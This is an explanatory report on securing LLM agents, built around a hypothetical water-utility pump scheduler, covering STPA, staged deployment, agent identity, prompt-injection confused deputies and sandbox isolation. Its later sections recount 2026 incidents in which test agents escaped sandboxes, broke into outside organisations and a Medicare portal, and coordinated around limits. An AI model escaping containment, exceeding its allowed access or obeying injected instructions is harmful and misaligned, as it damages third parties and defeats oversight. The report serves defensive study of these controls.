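All three could easily pass separate tests. The retrieval agent returns current data when the maintenance system responds promptly, as it would on a quiet test network. The planning agent's schedule is correct for the information it received. Leveson and Thomas list conditions that component tests depend on, including that parts behave the same alone as they do together and that no feedback loops connect them. The repeated replanning violates both conditions, because it is a feedback loop and it changes how the retrieval agent behaves.

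In this hypothetical scenario, part of the failure lies within a single agent, which invents an output. Better component tests would catch some of that, but they would not reveal that the planning agent cannot tell a fresh status from a stale one. That fault lies in the connection between the two agents, and the utility could fix it by requiring a time stamp on every status and rejecting any older than an hour.

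If such a failure happens, the agencies recommend investigating it with Causal Analysis using System Theory (CAST). *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) presents CAST and STPA as two applications of one theory, which treats safety and security as problems of control. Analysts use STPA to find weak controls before an accident. After an accident, they use CAST to find the weak controls that contributed to it. Investigators using CAST on the double outage would start from "the agent booked the wrong pump" and go on to ask why the control room had no chance to object and why the manager had made crew travel a goal. CAST has also been used well outside software. A master's thesis at MIT used it to study suicide and substance abuse among sailors during the overhaul of a US aircraft carrier, and identified flaws in the Navy's safety controls.

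### What analysts have found by applying STPA to AI

The closest published case to the pump scheduler is the calendar agent that Doshi and colleagues analysed, which has three tools for listing events, changing them and sending emails. The team adapted STPA by listing what each affected person values and turning each value into a loss. A user values privacy, for example, so one loss is the leak of private information. This can happen without an attacker. In their illustration, the agent moves a work meeting to make room for a medical appointment, and its notice to a colleague reveals the nature of the appointment.

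The team then turned its requirements into exact rules, for example that one email to every attendee must directly follow each change to an event. It wants software outside the agent to check every tool call against these rules. An automated search of a formal model of the system quickly found privacy leaks without the rules and none with them. The search covered only sequences of limited length in a simplified model, and it assumed that private data were correctly labelled. The team had not yet built the enforcement software for real agents. It also concludes that high-stakes settings may warrant very limited autonomy or no agent at all.

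Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied STPA to a coding agent inside a generic AI company. One unsafe action they identified was a shutdown command that comes after the agent has already produced harmful output. They found two causes, slow decision procedures and delayed feedback. In both cases, the command is late even though staff have it available and every component works.

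The same team also used the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which examines how ordinary variation in daily work can add up to a hazard. They had already used STPA to identify the hazard of safeguards that no longer match the agent's abilities, and they used FRAM to find everyday ways this could happen. Staff might grant one exception after another and drop alerts that never seem to catch anything, each time for a good reason. An operator that runs STPA only once could miss this gradual loosening.

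Carlucci and colleagues worked from public documents, so they did not confirm that any of these problems occur in practice, and they point out that other analysts might draw a different diagram. They also used an LLM to suggest candidate causes, which carries its own risks. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) presents an AI tool for hazard analysis and applies STPA to the tool itself. The hazards it identifies include an unlogged call to the model and a report emailed while errors remain unresolved.

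Charnetzki (2025) reports six typical hazard scenarios from an STPA of generative AI, including poor output that nobody detects and users who rely on the system too much or too little. For the pump scheduler, an example would be a planner who stops checking schedules because the first two hundred were good.

There is little evidence that STPA reduces harm from agents. Leveson and Thomas report that it found every cause that older methods found, and more, at lower cost, but they promote the method and the comparisons they cite do not concern LLM agents. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) treats it as an open question whether the underlying theory is as useful for AI systems. The best argument for a utility to use STPA is that it can reveal a missing phone call to the control room before a crew discovers the gap on site.

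The work involved in STPA can grow quickly. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) estimates that a system with only 5 components and 20 control actions could yield 80 unsafe control actions and 320 loss scenarios. At the same ratio, a scheduler that can book, move and cancel outages would yield 12 unsafe control actions and 48 loss scenarios, which a small team could review. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) cites a larger case, a Google pilot on the reliability of an online service. Two engineers worked on it part-time for five months and found defects. According to Google, finding those defects earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

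### Four stages of deployment

A good analysis still leaves the utility unsure how the agent will behave with real orders. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend phased deployment, in which the operator widens access and autonomy step by step and reduces them again after failures. They do not define the phases or set thresholds. The utility could use these four, with figures of its own choosing:

| Stage | Entry condition | Evidence to collect | Trigger for moving back |
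|---|---|---|---|
| Offline test | A finished STPA and a copy of the calendar in a sandbox | Schedules for past months and for constructed cases with a pump already out | Any double outage: correct the design and rerun every case |
| Read-only use beside staff | No double outage in the constructed cases | Differences between the agent's schedule and the planner's, with the reason for each | A double outage, or a type of live data that the test cases lacked: return to offline test |
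| Proposals for approval | Three months of schedules at least as good as the planner's, and approvers who can see live pump status | Corrections, refusals, review times and the share of planted errors that approvers catch | An approver passes a double outage, real or planted: return to read-only use |
| Limited action | A booking system that enforces the capacity rule, and staff who have practised cancelling bookings | Rejected bookings, overruns and calls in which the control room stops a crew | One attempted double outage, or loss of live pump status: return to proposals |

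In the fourth and last stage, the agent might book only routine work at stations with a spare pump, at least two days ahead, so that staff have time to cancel a bad booking. The utility can skip this stage if the agent's proposals already save most of the planner's time.

The evidence has to come from cases in which the dangerous mistake is possible. Suppose the utility books 40 outages a month, and in one case out of 20 the station's other pump is already unavailable. Six months of the agent working beside staff would then include only about 12 such cases. Even if the agent handled all 12 correctly, it could still get this situation wrong up to 22% of the time, by the same 95% standard. The utility can construct 300 such cases offline, and if the agent makes no mistakes on them, that limit falls to about 1%, although invented cases may be easier than real ones.

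During the proposal stage, a high approval rate alone is weak evidence that the agent's proposals are sound. Carlucci and colleagues warn that reviewers who read an agent's explanation along with its work tend to confirm what the agent meant to do instead of judging the work independently. The table therefore includes planted errors. The utility occasionally adds a double outage to the queue and records whether the approver stops it. If the approver misses it, someone must remove the planted booking afterwards.

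Reducing an agent's autonomy is harder to arrange than extending it. Carlucci and colleagues found that AI developers' published safety frameworks name a role with authority to expand a deployment but none with authority to shrink it. A utility can easily repeat this omission, because the project team has more reason to plan the next stage than a return to the previous one. The shift manager should be able to move the agent back one stage immediately, without a meeting and without having to prove that the agent was at fault.

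### Reopening the assessment after a change

When the vendor replaces the model, the agent's behaviour may change suddenly, while the alerts and the approvers' expectations are still based on the old model. Carlucci and colleagues call this a "model swap discontinuity". It can matter even if nothing breaks. For example, if the old model often confused similar pump names and the new one rarely does but misreads dates, approvers will keep checking the names and may miss the date errors.

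*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* treats changing the model as a control action that can itself be unsafe. A utility could change the model too late, after a known flaw has already caused trouble, or too early, before anyone has rerun the test cases. It could also change the model without knowing. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, one hazard was that the tool silently attributed two outputs to different model versions. The utility should therefore record the model version with every schedule, and its contract with the vendor should require notice of model changes.

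Which parts of the work must be repeated depends on what changed. A new model leaves the losses, hazards and control structure largely as they were, but it makes the test results unreliable and may add causes in step four. The agent should go back to the offline test and then work alongside staff for a shorter period. A new tool changes the control structure. If the scheduler can email crews, it can direct them without making a booking, so the booking system's capacity check no longer covers everything the scheduler does. The analysts have to return to step two and add a row of unsafe actions for the email tool.

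Changes at the station also matter. If the utility retires a spare pump or connects a new housing estate, a booking that was safe last year may now cut off the supply, even though the agent has not changed.

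## Agent identities and permissions

After the water utility chooses a task for its scheduling agent, it must decide what the agent's account may do. ASD's ACSC and its partners write that the privileges an operator gives an agent directly determine how much risk it can introduce. An agent cannot misuse access it does not have, so its permissions limit the damage it can do.

The limit depends on everything the agent can reach, which may be more than the utility meant to grant. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post of 27 August 2026, warns that even an agent with strictly limited access may gain more by exploiting a vulnerability or using a forgotten credential. If an engineer has left the booking system's administrator password in a folder the scheduler can read, the scheduler in effect has an administrator's rights.

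Agents can also give credentials away. SC Media's *Phishing the agent* describes tests by Okta, which sells identity software and so has a commercial interest in the subject. Okta asked one agent to complete a form for a fictitious business, and the agent entered all its stored passwords and keys in a visible field. Another refused to reveal a token in a chat, then posted a screenshot that showed it. Single cases can't show how often this happens, but they support the simple precaution of keeping keys in the software around the model, where the model can't read them.

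### One request from start to finish

Suppose the scheduler needs to book pump 2 out of service for a new bearing. With the controls that ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend, the request could go like this:

1. The agent's software proves its identity by signing a fresh challenge with a private key that no other agent has. A central policy service looks for the key in the register of approved agents and refuses any key that is missing.
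2. The software submits the request, which is to book pump 2 out on Thursday from 8 am to 4 pm, under a numbered work order, on behalf of the maintenance planner.
3. The policy service checks the task (the work order is open and concerns pump 2), the user (the planner may book outages in this district), the resource (the agent may write to this station's calendar) and the time (the agent may make bookings at this hour). If a check fails, or no rule covers the request, the service refuses.
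4. If every check succeeds, the service issues a token, a signed digital credential that the booking system will accept for this one operation during the next five minutes.
5. The booking system makes the entry. It records the agent, the planner, the request and the decision in a log that the agent cannot alter.
6. The token expires, and the agent has to start again for its next booking.

The agencies recommend deciding each request centrally and having credentials expire when the job is complete, but they set no durations, so the five minutes are only an example. The policy service is conventional software with fixed rules, so a persuasive email cannot make it grant an exception. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (2026) reports on guidance by specialists from Amazon's cloud business AWS and the SANS Institute, a security training organisation.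 These specialists consider refusal by default at each tool call the most important design pattern for agent security.

Short-lived tokens mainly protect against theft. If the scheduler books 40 outages a month, its five-minute tokens are valid for 200 minutes, or less than 0.5% of the month, while a permanent key is valid all the time. In August 2025, attackers stole access tokens belonging to Drift, an AI sales chat agent, and used them to take data from more than 700 organisations. Kovalsky, in *The First Federal Guidance on AI Agents Is Here*, attributes the scale of the theft to broad access that customers rarely reviewed. He works for a security vendor, but the case shows how much one set of tokens can expose even when the agent does nothing wrong.

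Token expiry gives little protection against an agent that is itself misbehaving. If a hidden instruction has taken over the scheduler, the scheduler can request a new token every five minutes, and the policy service will issue one each time the request meets its rules.

### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a trusted program that a less privileged party tricks into doing something that party could not do directly. ASD's ACSC and its co-authors illustrate this with a hypothetical agent that approves purchases and corresponds with suppliers. To reduce friction, the organisation gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and it evaluates these permissions only at deployment. Other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's output. An attacker then compromises a low-risk tool connected to the agent and can use the agent's privileges. The attacker uses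 carefully worded requests to get contracts changed and payments approved. The logs look legitimate because they show the actions of a trusted agent, which delays detection.

The agencies do not match their recommendations to the steps of the scenario, but one could do so as follows:

| Step in the scenario | Check that would have stopped or exposed it |
|---|---|
| The agent receives broad access to finance, email and contracts | Least privilege: the agent can read contracts but not change them, and can approve only payments that match an existing order |
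| The organisation evaluates permissions only at deployment | A policy decision on every request, and a regular review of the rules |
| Other agents trust the procurement agent's output | Each agent compares a payment with the order record before acting on it |
| The attacker uses a compromised tool to gain the agent's privileges | The tool has its own identity and minimal access, and the agent's tokens do not work without the agent's key |
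| The attacker's requests lead the agent to change contracts and approve payments | The policy service checks the rights of whoever is behind the request, as well as the agent's |
| The logs show only a trusted agent | The log names the requester and each tool or agent that passed the request on |

Checking the requester's permissions is the specific remedy for a confused deputy, and it works well when the requester is known. If a junior clerk asks the agent to change a contract, the policy service refuses because the clerk has no right to do so. But if a supplier hides an instruction in an invoice that the agent is processing for the head of procurement, the resulting request carries her name and passes the check, because she is allowed to change contracts. To block such requests, the organisation needs a narrower rule that an agent processing an invoice cannot change contracts for anyone.

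According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, NIST similarly holds that stopping a confused deputy takes several controls together, including least privilege, controlled delegation and access decisions that always follow fixed rules. The specialists from AWS and SANS argue that risk is concentrated in an agent that has sensitive data, a way to communicate with outsiders and exposure to untrusted content. The procurement agent has all three, since it reads contracts, writes to suppliers and receives their emails.

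### Why a permission goes stale

The agencies use a second hypothetical case, from customer support, to show the danger of checking permissions only at start-up. An agent sorts support tickets and calls other software to look up accounts. The organisation adds another company's scheduling component without thoroughly reviewing its privileges and grants broad access when the system starts. An attacker later compromises the component. Because the agent still relies on stored permission decisions, the attacker can reach functions that manage customer accounts. Weak network boundaries then let the attacker move to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

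Permissions depend on facts that can change. A utility's scheduling agent might start on Monday with authority to act for a planner, who then moves to another department on Wednesday. If the agent checks her permissions only at start-up, it can keep booking outages in her name until someone restarts it, perhaps weeks later. Checking each request against the current staff list would block those bookings.

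Repeating the check does not help if the rule tests the wrong condition. In the support case, the compromised component might still be on the approved list, so a rule that only checks the list would allow all its requests. A rule that also requires an open ticket from the customer concerned would block most of them. The task check in step 3 adds this kind of requirement, but many organisations may be unable to implement it. Zuplo's *What Regulators Now Expect From AI Agents* cites a survey by the vendor Kiteworks in which 63% of respondents could not enforce limits on what agents use their access for. Zuplo and Kiteworks both sell products in this area, so the figure is at most a rough indication.

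Checking every request also makes the policy service a common point of failure. If it goes down, the safe default is to refuse every request, which stops all the agents at once. The utility could let the booking system reuse a decision for one minute. This would keep it working through a brief outage, but a withdrawn permission could stay in force for up to a minute. That seems reasonable for bookings made two days ahead, but not for commands to equipment.

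### Registers, delegation and separate roles

Suppose the utility runs one scheduling agent in each of three districts and gives all of them the planner's login. When a bad booking appears, the log shows the planner's name, so nobody can tell whether she made it or which agent did. To stop one agent, the utility has to change the password, which also locks out the planner and the other two agents. NIST reports that people commonly hand their own credentials to agents. ASD's ACSC and its partners instead want developers to give each agent its own cryptographic identity.

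They also recommend a trusted register that links each identity to its authorised roles. Operators should periodically check it against the agents that are running. This can reveal a trial agent that somebody forgot to switch off, or a key that still works months after its agent was retired. Kovalsky uses the term "authority drift" for the gradual growth of an agent's access as staff connect it to new systems and nobody reviews the total. He claims that few US federal agencies can list on demand everything their agents can reach.

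The agencies advise operators to prohibit agents from changing their own privileges, because an agent that could edit the register or its own permissions would make both useless. The utility also has to block indirect ways for agents to gain privileges. For example, if the scheduler can add members to a staff group that may approve overtime, it can add itself and gain that right without changing its own account. SpruceID, a digital identity company, suggests that an agent needing more access send a structured request to a human approver or another authorised agent. The request should include enough context that the approver doesn't have to reconstruct what the agent was doing.

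Agents may also pass rights to one another. The scheduler might ask a retrieval agent to look up pump 1's repair history and delegate the right to read that record for ten minutes. ASD's ACSC and its co-authors want every delegation to have an explicit expiry time and a record of who granted what to whom. Without an expiry time, the retrieval agent would keep the rights from every job it had helped with. The delegated right should also be no wider than the task requires, so the retrieval agent can read that one record but cannot make bookings.

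The agencies also recommend separating duties among roles such as "Orchestrator", "Reader" and "Actuator". They do not define these roles, but at the utility the reader could open emails and pump records, the orchestrator could plan the work, and the actuator (here software, not a device that moves a valve) could make bookings. A hidden instruction in a supplier's email would then reach an agent that cannot make bookings.

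The instruction can still reach the orchestrator if the reader copies it into a summary. The utility can reduce this risk by having the reader return only fixed fields, such as part number and delivery date, and by making the software reject anything else. An attacker could still supply a false delivery date, but not a sentence that the orchestrator might follow as an instruction.

### Standards for agent identity in 2026

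Most of the technical pieces for such a system already exist, because organisations have long had to identify ordinary software. NIST and its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example systems from commercial products, point to these among others:

| Need | Standard or specification | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the agent | SPIFFE | Cryptographic identities for running software |
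| Grant limited access | OAuth 2.0 | Tokens that let a program act within set limits, often for a user |
| Describe one exact action | Rich Authorization Requests | Finer detail than the broad categories in ordinary tokens |
| Make stolen tokens useless | DPoP | A link between the token and its holder's private key |
| Consult the policy service | AuthZEN | A common format for asking for a decision |
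| Delegate along a chain | Transaction Tokens | A way to narrow rights as one program calls another, still in development |

The NCCoE opened its work on agents on 5 February 2026 with a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). The paper proposed a project to show how existing standards apply to agents, and comments were due by 2 April. The first effort would cover agents inside an enterprise but not those from untrusted outside sources. The paper lists office work, security analysis and software development as possible uses, and gives no example from a plant or control room.

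*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses. In a separate response to NIST, the OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops identity standards, warned that agents require finer-grained answers from identity systems than organisations have so far implemented. On 15 September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse. The same month, the NCCoE outlined a demonstration of agent identity in software development and operations, according to FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI*.

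*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), published on 27 October, sets out ten principles. Under these principles, each agent has an accountable identity that investigators can trace to whoever launched it, and its access is minimal, temporary and revocable. The principles also separate what an agent may do from what it decides to try. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet every principle, according to Biometric Update.

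NCCoE plans to end the project with a practice guide that includes working examples from the laboratory. In mid-November, its *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* still listed the project as soliciting comments, with a draft project description yet to come. So a utility that wants to deploy an agent now has components and principles to work with, but no NCCoE reference design for combining them and no published measurements of how well they work together.

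### Where permissions fall short

Older infrastructure systems often cannot distinguish one user from another. Many control rooms use a single operator login for a whole shift so that nobody has to wait to log in during an emergency. Many older controllers accept any correctly formed command that reaches them, whoever sent it, and cannot check an agent's cryptographic identity.

The utility can put a gateway in front of the old system. The gateway checks the agent's identity and permissions, then passes approved requests on through the shared account. It also records which agent made each request, although the old system's log still shows only "operator". The gateway can control only the requests that go through it, so the utility has to block every other network path between the agent and the equipment.

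Some tasks have access needs that nobody can list beforehand. In the concept paper, Booth and colleagues ask, as an open question, how to establish least privilege when an agent's necessary actions are not fully predictable. When a bearing arrives late, for example, the scheduler may need a neighbouring district's crew roster for the first time. The utility can grant access to every roster in advance, which abandons least privilege, or refuse access and leave the job to a planner. It can also ask a person to approve each request, but NIST warns that people who get frequent requests learn to click "allow" without thinking.

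Trialling the agent alongside staff reduces the problem. The utility starts with narrow permissions, records every refused request for a few months, and adds the access that ordinary work needs. A trial without emergencies will not show what access the agent needs during a flood or a burst main, when a refusal does the most harm, so the utility also needs a planner who can do the scheduling without the agent.

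Permissions also cannot stop an agent from doing harm with access it legitimately has. According to the chief executive's account in IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?*, the agent that deleted the production database of the software company PocketOS in 2026 had blanket permission to run deletion commands. Narrower permissions would have helped there, but some dangerous actions are part of an agent's job. The scheduler, for example, must be able to book out either pump. If it books both for the same morning, each request can have a valid identity, an open work order, an authorised planner and a fresh token. The utility still needs the booking system's capacity rule to catch the mistake, because that rule checks the effect of a booking rather than the agent's right to request it.

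## Sandboxes and network isolation

Permission checks apply only to requests that go through them. If the water utility's scheduling agent can also reach the booking system's database directly, or read an engineer's folder of passwords, it can bypass the policy service. A sandbox blocks these other routes by restricting what the agent's software can access on the computer and over the network.

The language model usually runs on the vendor's computers, outside the utility's control. The utility's sandbox contains the software that passes text to the model and runs the tools the model requests, along with any code the model writes.

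### Four forms of sandbox

A sandbox for the scheduler should separate it from the rest of the utility's systems in four respects:

- Files: the software sees only the folders that staff have placed in the sandbox, such as this month's work orders.
- Processes: it cannot inspect, change or stop other running programs, including the one that monitors it.
- Credentials: keys stay outside, where other software adds them to approved requests.
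- Network: it can open connections only to destinations the utility has chosen.

The main types of sandbox differ in how much they share with the host, the computer they run on. The most important shared part is the kernel, the core of an operating system, which gives programs access to files, memory and the network.

| Form | Shared with the host | What a failure exposes | Speed and upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|
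| Operating-system restrictions: rules on which files and functions a program may use | The kernel and most installed software | Whatever the agent's account can reach or, after a kernel failure, the whole host | Almost no loss of speed, but staff must write rules for each program and revise them after updates |
| Container: a package with its own files and its own view of processes and network | The kernel | The host and every other container on it | Starts quickly and runs at nearly full speed, but staff must keep rebuilding it with patched software |
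| Virtual machine: a simulated computer with its own kernel | The hardware and the hypervisor, the program that divides it up | The host and the other virtual machines on it | Usually starts more slowly and needs more memory, and adds another operating system to patch |
| Physically separate machine | No computer hardware, but often the network and the administrators' accounts | That machine and whatever its connections and accounts can reach | Full speed, but the utility has to buy, house and maintain it, and resetting it takes longest |

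Engineers generally consider a virtual machine a stronger sandbox than a container, because a hypervisor offers far fewer functions to attack than a kernel. Careless settings can cancel this advantage. For example, if someone shares the host's folders with the sandbox for convenience, the agent can read them without having to escape the sandbox.

ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend sandboxes but do not compare these forms. If the scheduler only runs a few fixed tools, a container is probably enough, provided its host does no other important work. If the scheduler writes and runs its own code, or opens attachments from unknown senders, a virtual machine is worth the extra memory. A separate machine makes most sense where the host also has access to something the utility cannot risk losing.

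### One permitted and one refused connection

A virtual machine with an open internet connection protects its host well but gives almost no protection to systems elsewhere. The utility therefore also needs to control outbound traffic. It can send all of it through a gateway, a server that permits connections only to destinations on an allow list. The October 2026 practices from NIST, the NSA and CISA include strict allow lists and a monitored gateway, according to National Law Review.

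Suppose the scheduler's list contains only the model vendor's service, the booking system and the maintenance records. The agent now tries to book pump 2 out of service.

1. The agent's software tries to connect to the booking system. The sandbox has only one network exit, which leads to the gateway.
2. The gateway identifies the sandbox and finds the booking system on its list, with permission to read and create bookings.
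3. The gateway opens its own connection to the booking system, confirms that it has reached the real one, and forwards the request.
4. The booking system checks the agent's token and the station's remaining capacity, then replies through the gateway.
5. The gateway records the time, the sandbox, the destination and the amount of data sent each way.

Later, a supplier emails that a bearing is late and includes a link to a tracking page. The agent requests the page, but the gateway has no entry for that site, so it refuses the connection before any data leaves the utility, including the query that would look up the site's network address. The gateway records the attempt and returns an error, and the agent's software passes the question to a planner.

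The gateway can refuse the link without determining whether it is genuine. If the link is genuine, as it may well be, the refusal delays the planner by a minute. If the email was an attempt to make the agent send crew rosters to an attacker, the refusal protects the rosters.

An allow list needs regular maintenance. When a vendor moves its service to a new address, the agent stops working until someone updates the list. Staff may be tempted to avoid these interruptions by approving a cloud provider's entire domain, which could also allow connections to thousands of the provider's other customers. Narrow entries cause more interruptions but leave an attacker fewer places to send data.

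Staff also have to check what each approved destination can reach. If the maintenance system can send email or fetch pages from the internet, the agent may be able to use it to bypass the gateway. The utility should either remove those functions from the agent's view of the system or apply an allow list to the maintenance system as well.

### Disposable environments, zones and logs

A single-use environment lasts for one job. The utility creates it from a template that staff have checked and deletes it when the job ends, along with any malicious file that arrived by email. This adds a short delay at each start, and the agent loses anything it learned. Many operators will want to keep the agent's memory in a separate store, but a planted instruction can survive there. The scheduler could keep only fixed fields, such as a pump's number and its last service date, and discard free text.

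ASD's ACSC and its co-authors also recommend placing high-risk agents in separate domains. The utility might put the agent that reads outside email in one zone and the agent that makes bookings in another, with a single connection for the fixed fields that pass between them. An attacker who takes over the email reader would then find himself in a zone with no direct route to the booking system. (The boundary between office and plant networks needs stronger measures, including equipment that passes data in one direction only.)

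Each additional zone adds work, because someone has to decide what may pass between every pair. Three zones make three pairs, while six make 15. A small utility may do better with three zones whose rules it understands than with six that nobody has time to review.

The agencies want agents isolated in enclaves with no write access to logs. In practice, the gateway and the host send their records to a separate server that accepts new entries but does not allow changes to existing ones. A misbehaving agent then cannot erase the evidence the way the patching agent deleted the firewall logs in the agencies' example.

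The logs record the agent's requests, so the agent still influences what they contain. If the utility uses another AI model to read the logs, a request could include text that the second model treats as an instruction. National Law Review reports that, under the October practices, organisations should treat the output they monitor as a possible attack on the monitor.

### Sandboxes for testing and for live work

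In a test, the utility can cut every route from the scheduling agent to its real systems, so that even disastrous bookings affect no one. It gives the agent a copy of the calendar, a simulated booking system and invented suppliers, and deletes them all afterwards.

In live operation, the scheduler is useful only if its bookings send crews to pumps, so at least one route out of the sandbox has to stay open. Containment is weakest on this route because the gateway lets through any booking in the right form, and deleting the sandbox does not cancel bookings already sent. The utility has to rely on permissions, the capacity rule and the crew's call to the control room to catch bad bookings.

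Mistakes often happen when staff turn one kind of sandbox into the other. An engineer who builds a test environment by copying the live one may leave the live booking system on the allow list, so test bookings take real pumps out of service. A small conventional program can guard against this. Before each test, it tries to reach the live booking system and a harmless outside website from inside the sandbox, and it cancels the test if either responds.

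AI developers adopted a similar check in 2026, after test environments they believed were sealed turned out not to be. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out practices for partners that test its models' hacking abilities without the usual safeguards. By default, the sandbox may connect only to the service that runs the model, the keys stay outside the sandbox, and the partner verifies the configuration before every evaluation. The partner should also have the model try to escape, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. Few utilities could run this escape test themselves, but they could ask a vendor whether it has run one.

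### Boundaries that failed in 2026

A breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, prompted much of this work. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models, mainly one used only for internal research, in sandboxes it had set up. The sandboxes had no direct internet access, but they could reach an internal OpenAI service that supplied software packages and was connected to the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents got out through previously unknown flaws in this service and broke into Hugging Face, where they obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data. They also gained control of a customer's application on Modal, a cloud platform, and of one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI says its customers' data was unaffected.

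The failure had been developing for weeks. An OpenAI team saw unauthorised internet access in late May. In early July, the security team repaired and rebuilt the package service after an outage without recognising the wider problem, and the tests resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signals that the company missed or did not act on. Two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, also investigated, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. Most of what is known about the earlier weeks therefore comes from OpenAI.

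OpenAI responded with more isolated sandboxes and with network controls meant to ensure that compromising one service no longer gives access to the internet. It now requires monitoring of its more capable models' written reasoning in all training and testing where they use tools. It also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models intended for release while it hardened its research systems and tested them for weaknesses. On 26 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while it used smaller runs to check its safeguards and the models' behaviour. That month, OpenAI kept a significant number of workloads for its Astra models paused until it had moved them to environments with stricter safeguards.

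After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed its own hacking tests and found that its models had entered the systems of three outside organisations. The models did not have to break out of the test environments, because these were connected to the open internet. Irregular, a company that builds such tests, had supplied the environments. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the connection to a misunderstanding between the two companies, which left a misconfiguration that neither had noticed. One organisation lost credentials and had several hundred rows of live data exposed. In another incident, a malicious package ran on 15 outside systems, and the model used credentials from a security company's system to gain further access. In the third, a model compromised an organisation's internet-facing application.

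Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further case of similar severity, although its own model, Claude, did the detailed review. Anthropic also partly withdrew its explanation that the models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. It now considers the models' reasoning biased towards that conclusion despite considerable evidence that the targets were real. The company added real-time monitoring that can block an action and end a test, and it now requires partners that test unreleased models with reduced safeguards to follow its new practices.

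The agent that entered an Australian government website on 19 June had a more ordinary task: researching public spending on medicines for an internal OpenAI evaluation. After it failed to get non-public data from one agency, it gained access to a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. The agent viewed unpublished aggregate statistics and internal file names, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’ to reveal agents*, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had read patient records.

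An agent that researches public spending needs the web, so OpenAI could hardly have cut it off from the internet. OpenAI's limit on what the agent would do online failed, and so did the portal's own access controls, for which Services Australia was responsible. The prime minister said investigators would also examine why government systems had not detected the intrusion, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

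Services Australia confirmed the weakness and hardened the portal. OpenAI now monitors its tests in real time, and an alarm sounds if a model uses the internet in an unplanned way. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026) adds that OpenAI says this system allowed it to warn New South Wales within 48 hours about another intrusion.

### How much of this applies to a utility

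Most of these agents, like those in the UK tests, were told to hack something and ran without some of the usual safeguards. OpenAI later built a test of how readily a model would attack infrastructure during such an exercise. The company found that this tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the software and standing instructions of the commercial ChatGPT product. OpenAI designed and ran the test itself, but the result is a good reason not to assume that commercial agents would have the same incident rates.

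There are also few cases. In *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*, lawyers at Lowenstein Sandler considered the first two disclosures too few to establish an industry pattern, but enough to show that the risk is no longer hypothetical. The later cases still come mainly from two developers.

The causes are more relevant to a utility than the rates. Anthropic and Irregular each misunderstood what the other had set up, which could just as easily happen between a utility and the contractor that installs its scheduler. OpenAI's package service was there for routine software installation. Both arrangements were unsafe even without a highly capable model. Anthropic says its incidents would not have occurred if the environments had been isolated as intended, and the simple connection test described earlier could have revealed the open path before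 the first run.

The Medicare case is closest to ordinary office work. A utility might well ask an agent to collect pump prices or rainfall records from the web. If the allow list includes a supplier's public website, the gateway alone cannot guarantee that the agent will respect that site's limits. The utility can reduce the risk by having conventional software download the pages and giving the agent only the copies.

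Blocked agents also need an approved way to stop. In OpenAI's hacking test, the models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks before the incident, and those 198 tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another while looking for ways around the limits. In Anthropic's fourth incident, the model broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. Anthropic now tells partners to confirm that every challenge can be solved in principle. A utility can't guarantee a delivery date for every bearing, so its scheduler should be able to mark a job "needs planner" and stop there. Staff should not count such jobs against the scheduler.

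### Layers with a shared weakness

Anthropic acknowledged that it had relied largely on "a single layer of defense", the configuration of the test environment. The May guidance recommends several overlapping layers, so that an error in one does not leave the system exposed. Overlapping layers help more when they fail for different reasons.

Suppose the utility has three layers that each miss 10% of dangerous actions. If the layers fail independently, all three miss the same action only 0.1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If half of each layer's misses instead come from one configuration error that disables all three, at least 5% of dangerous actions get through, or at least 50 times as many.

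OpenAI's sandboxes had a weakness of this kind. In many of them, the company had not enabled internet access or communication between agents. These restrictions were nominally separate, but both depended on the package service. Agents used it to reach the internet and to leave messages for one another, so they could share findings across tests that OpenAI had meant to keep separate.

In Anthropic's tests, the instructions told the model that it had no internet access. This could have been a second layer of protection, but it relied on the same false assumption as the configuration. The connection was actually open, so the instruction was misleading, and Anthropic thinks it may have led the model to doubt that the systems it saw were real. The company now advises partners to write "You should not access the internet" instead, because a prohibition remains correct even if the configuration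 is wrong.

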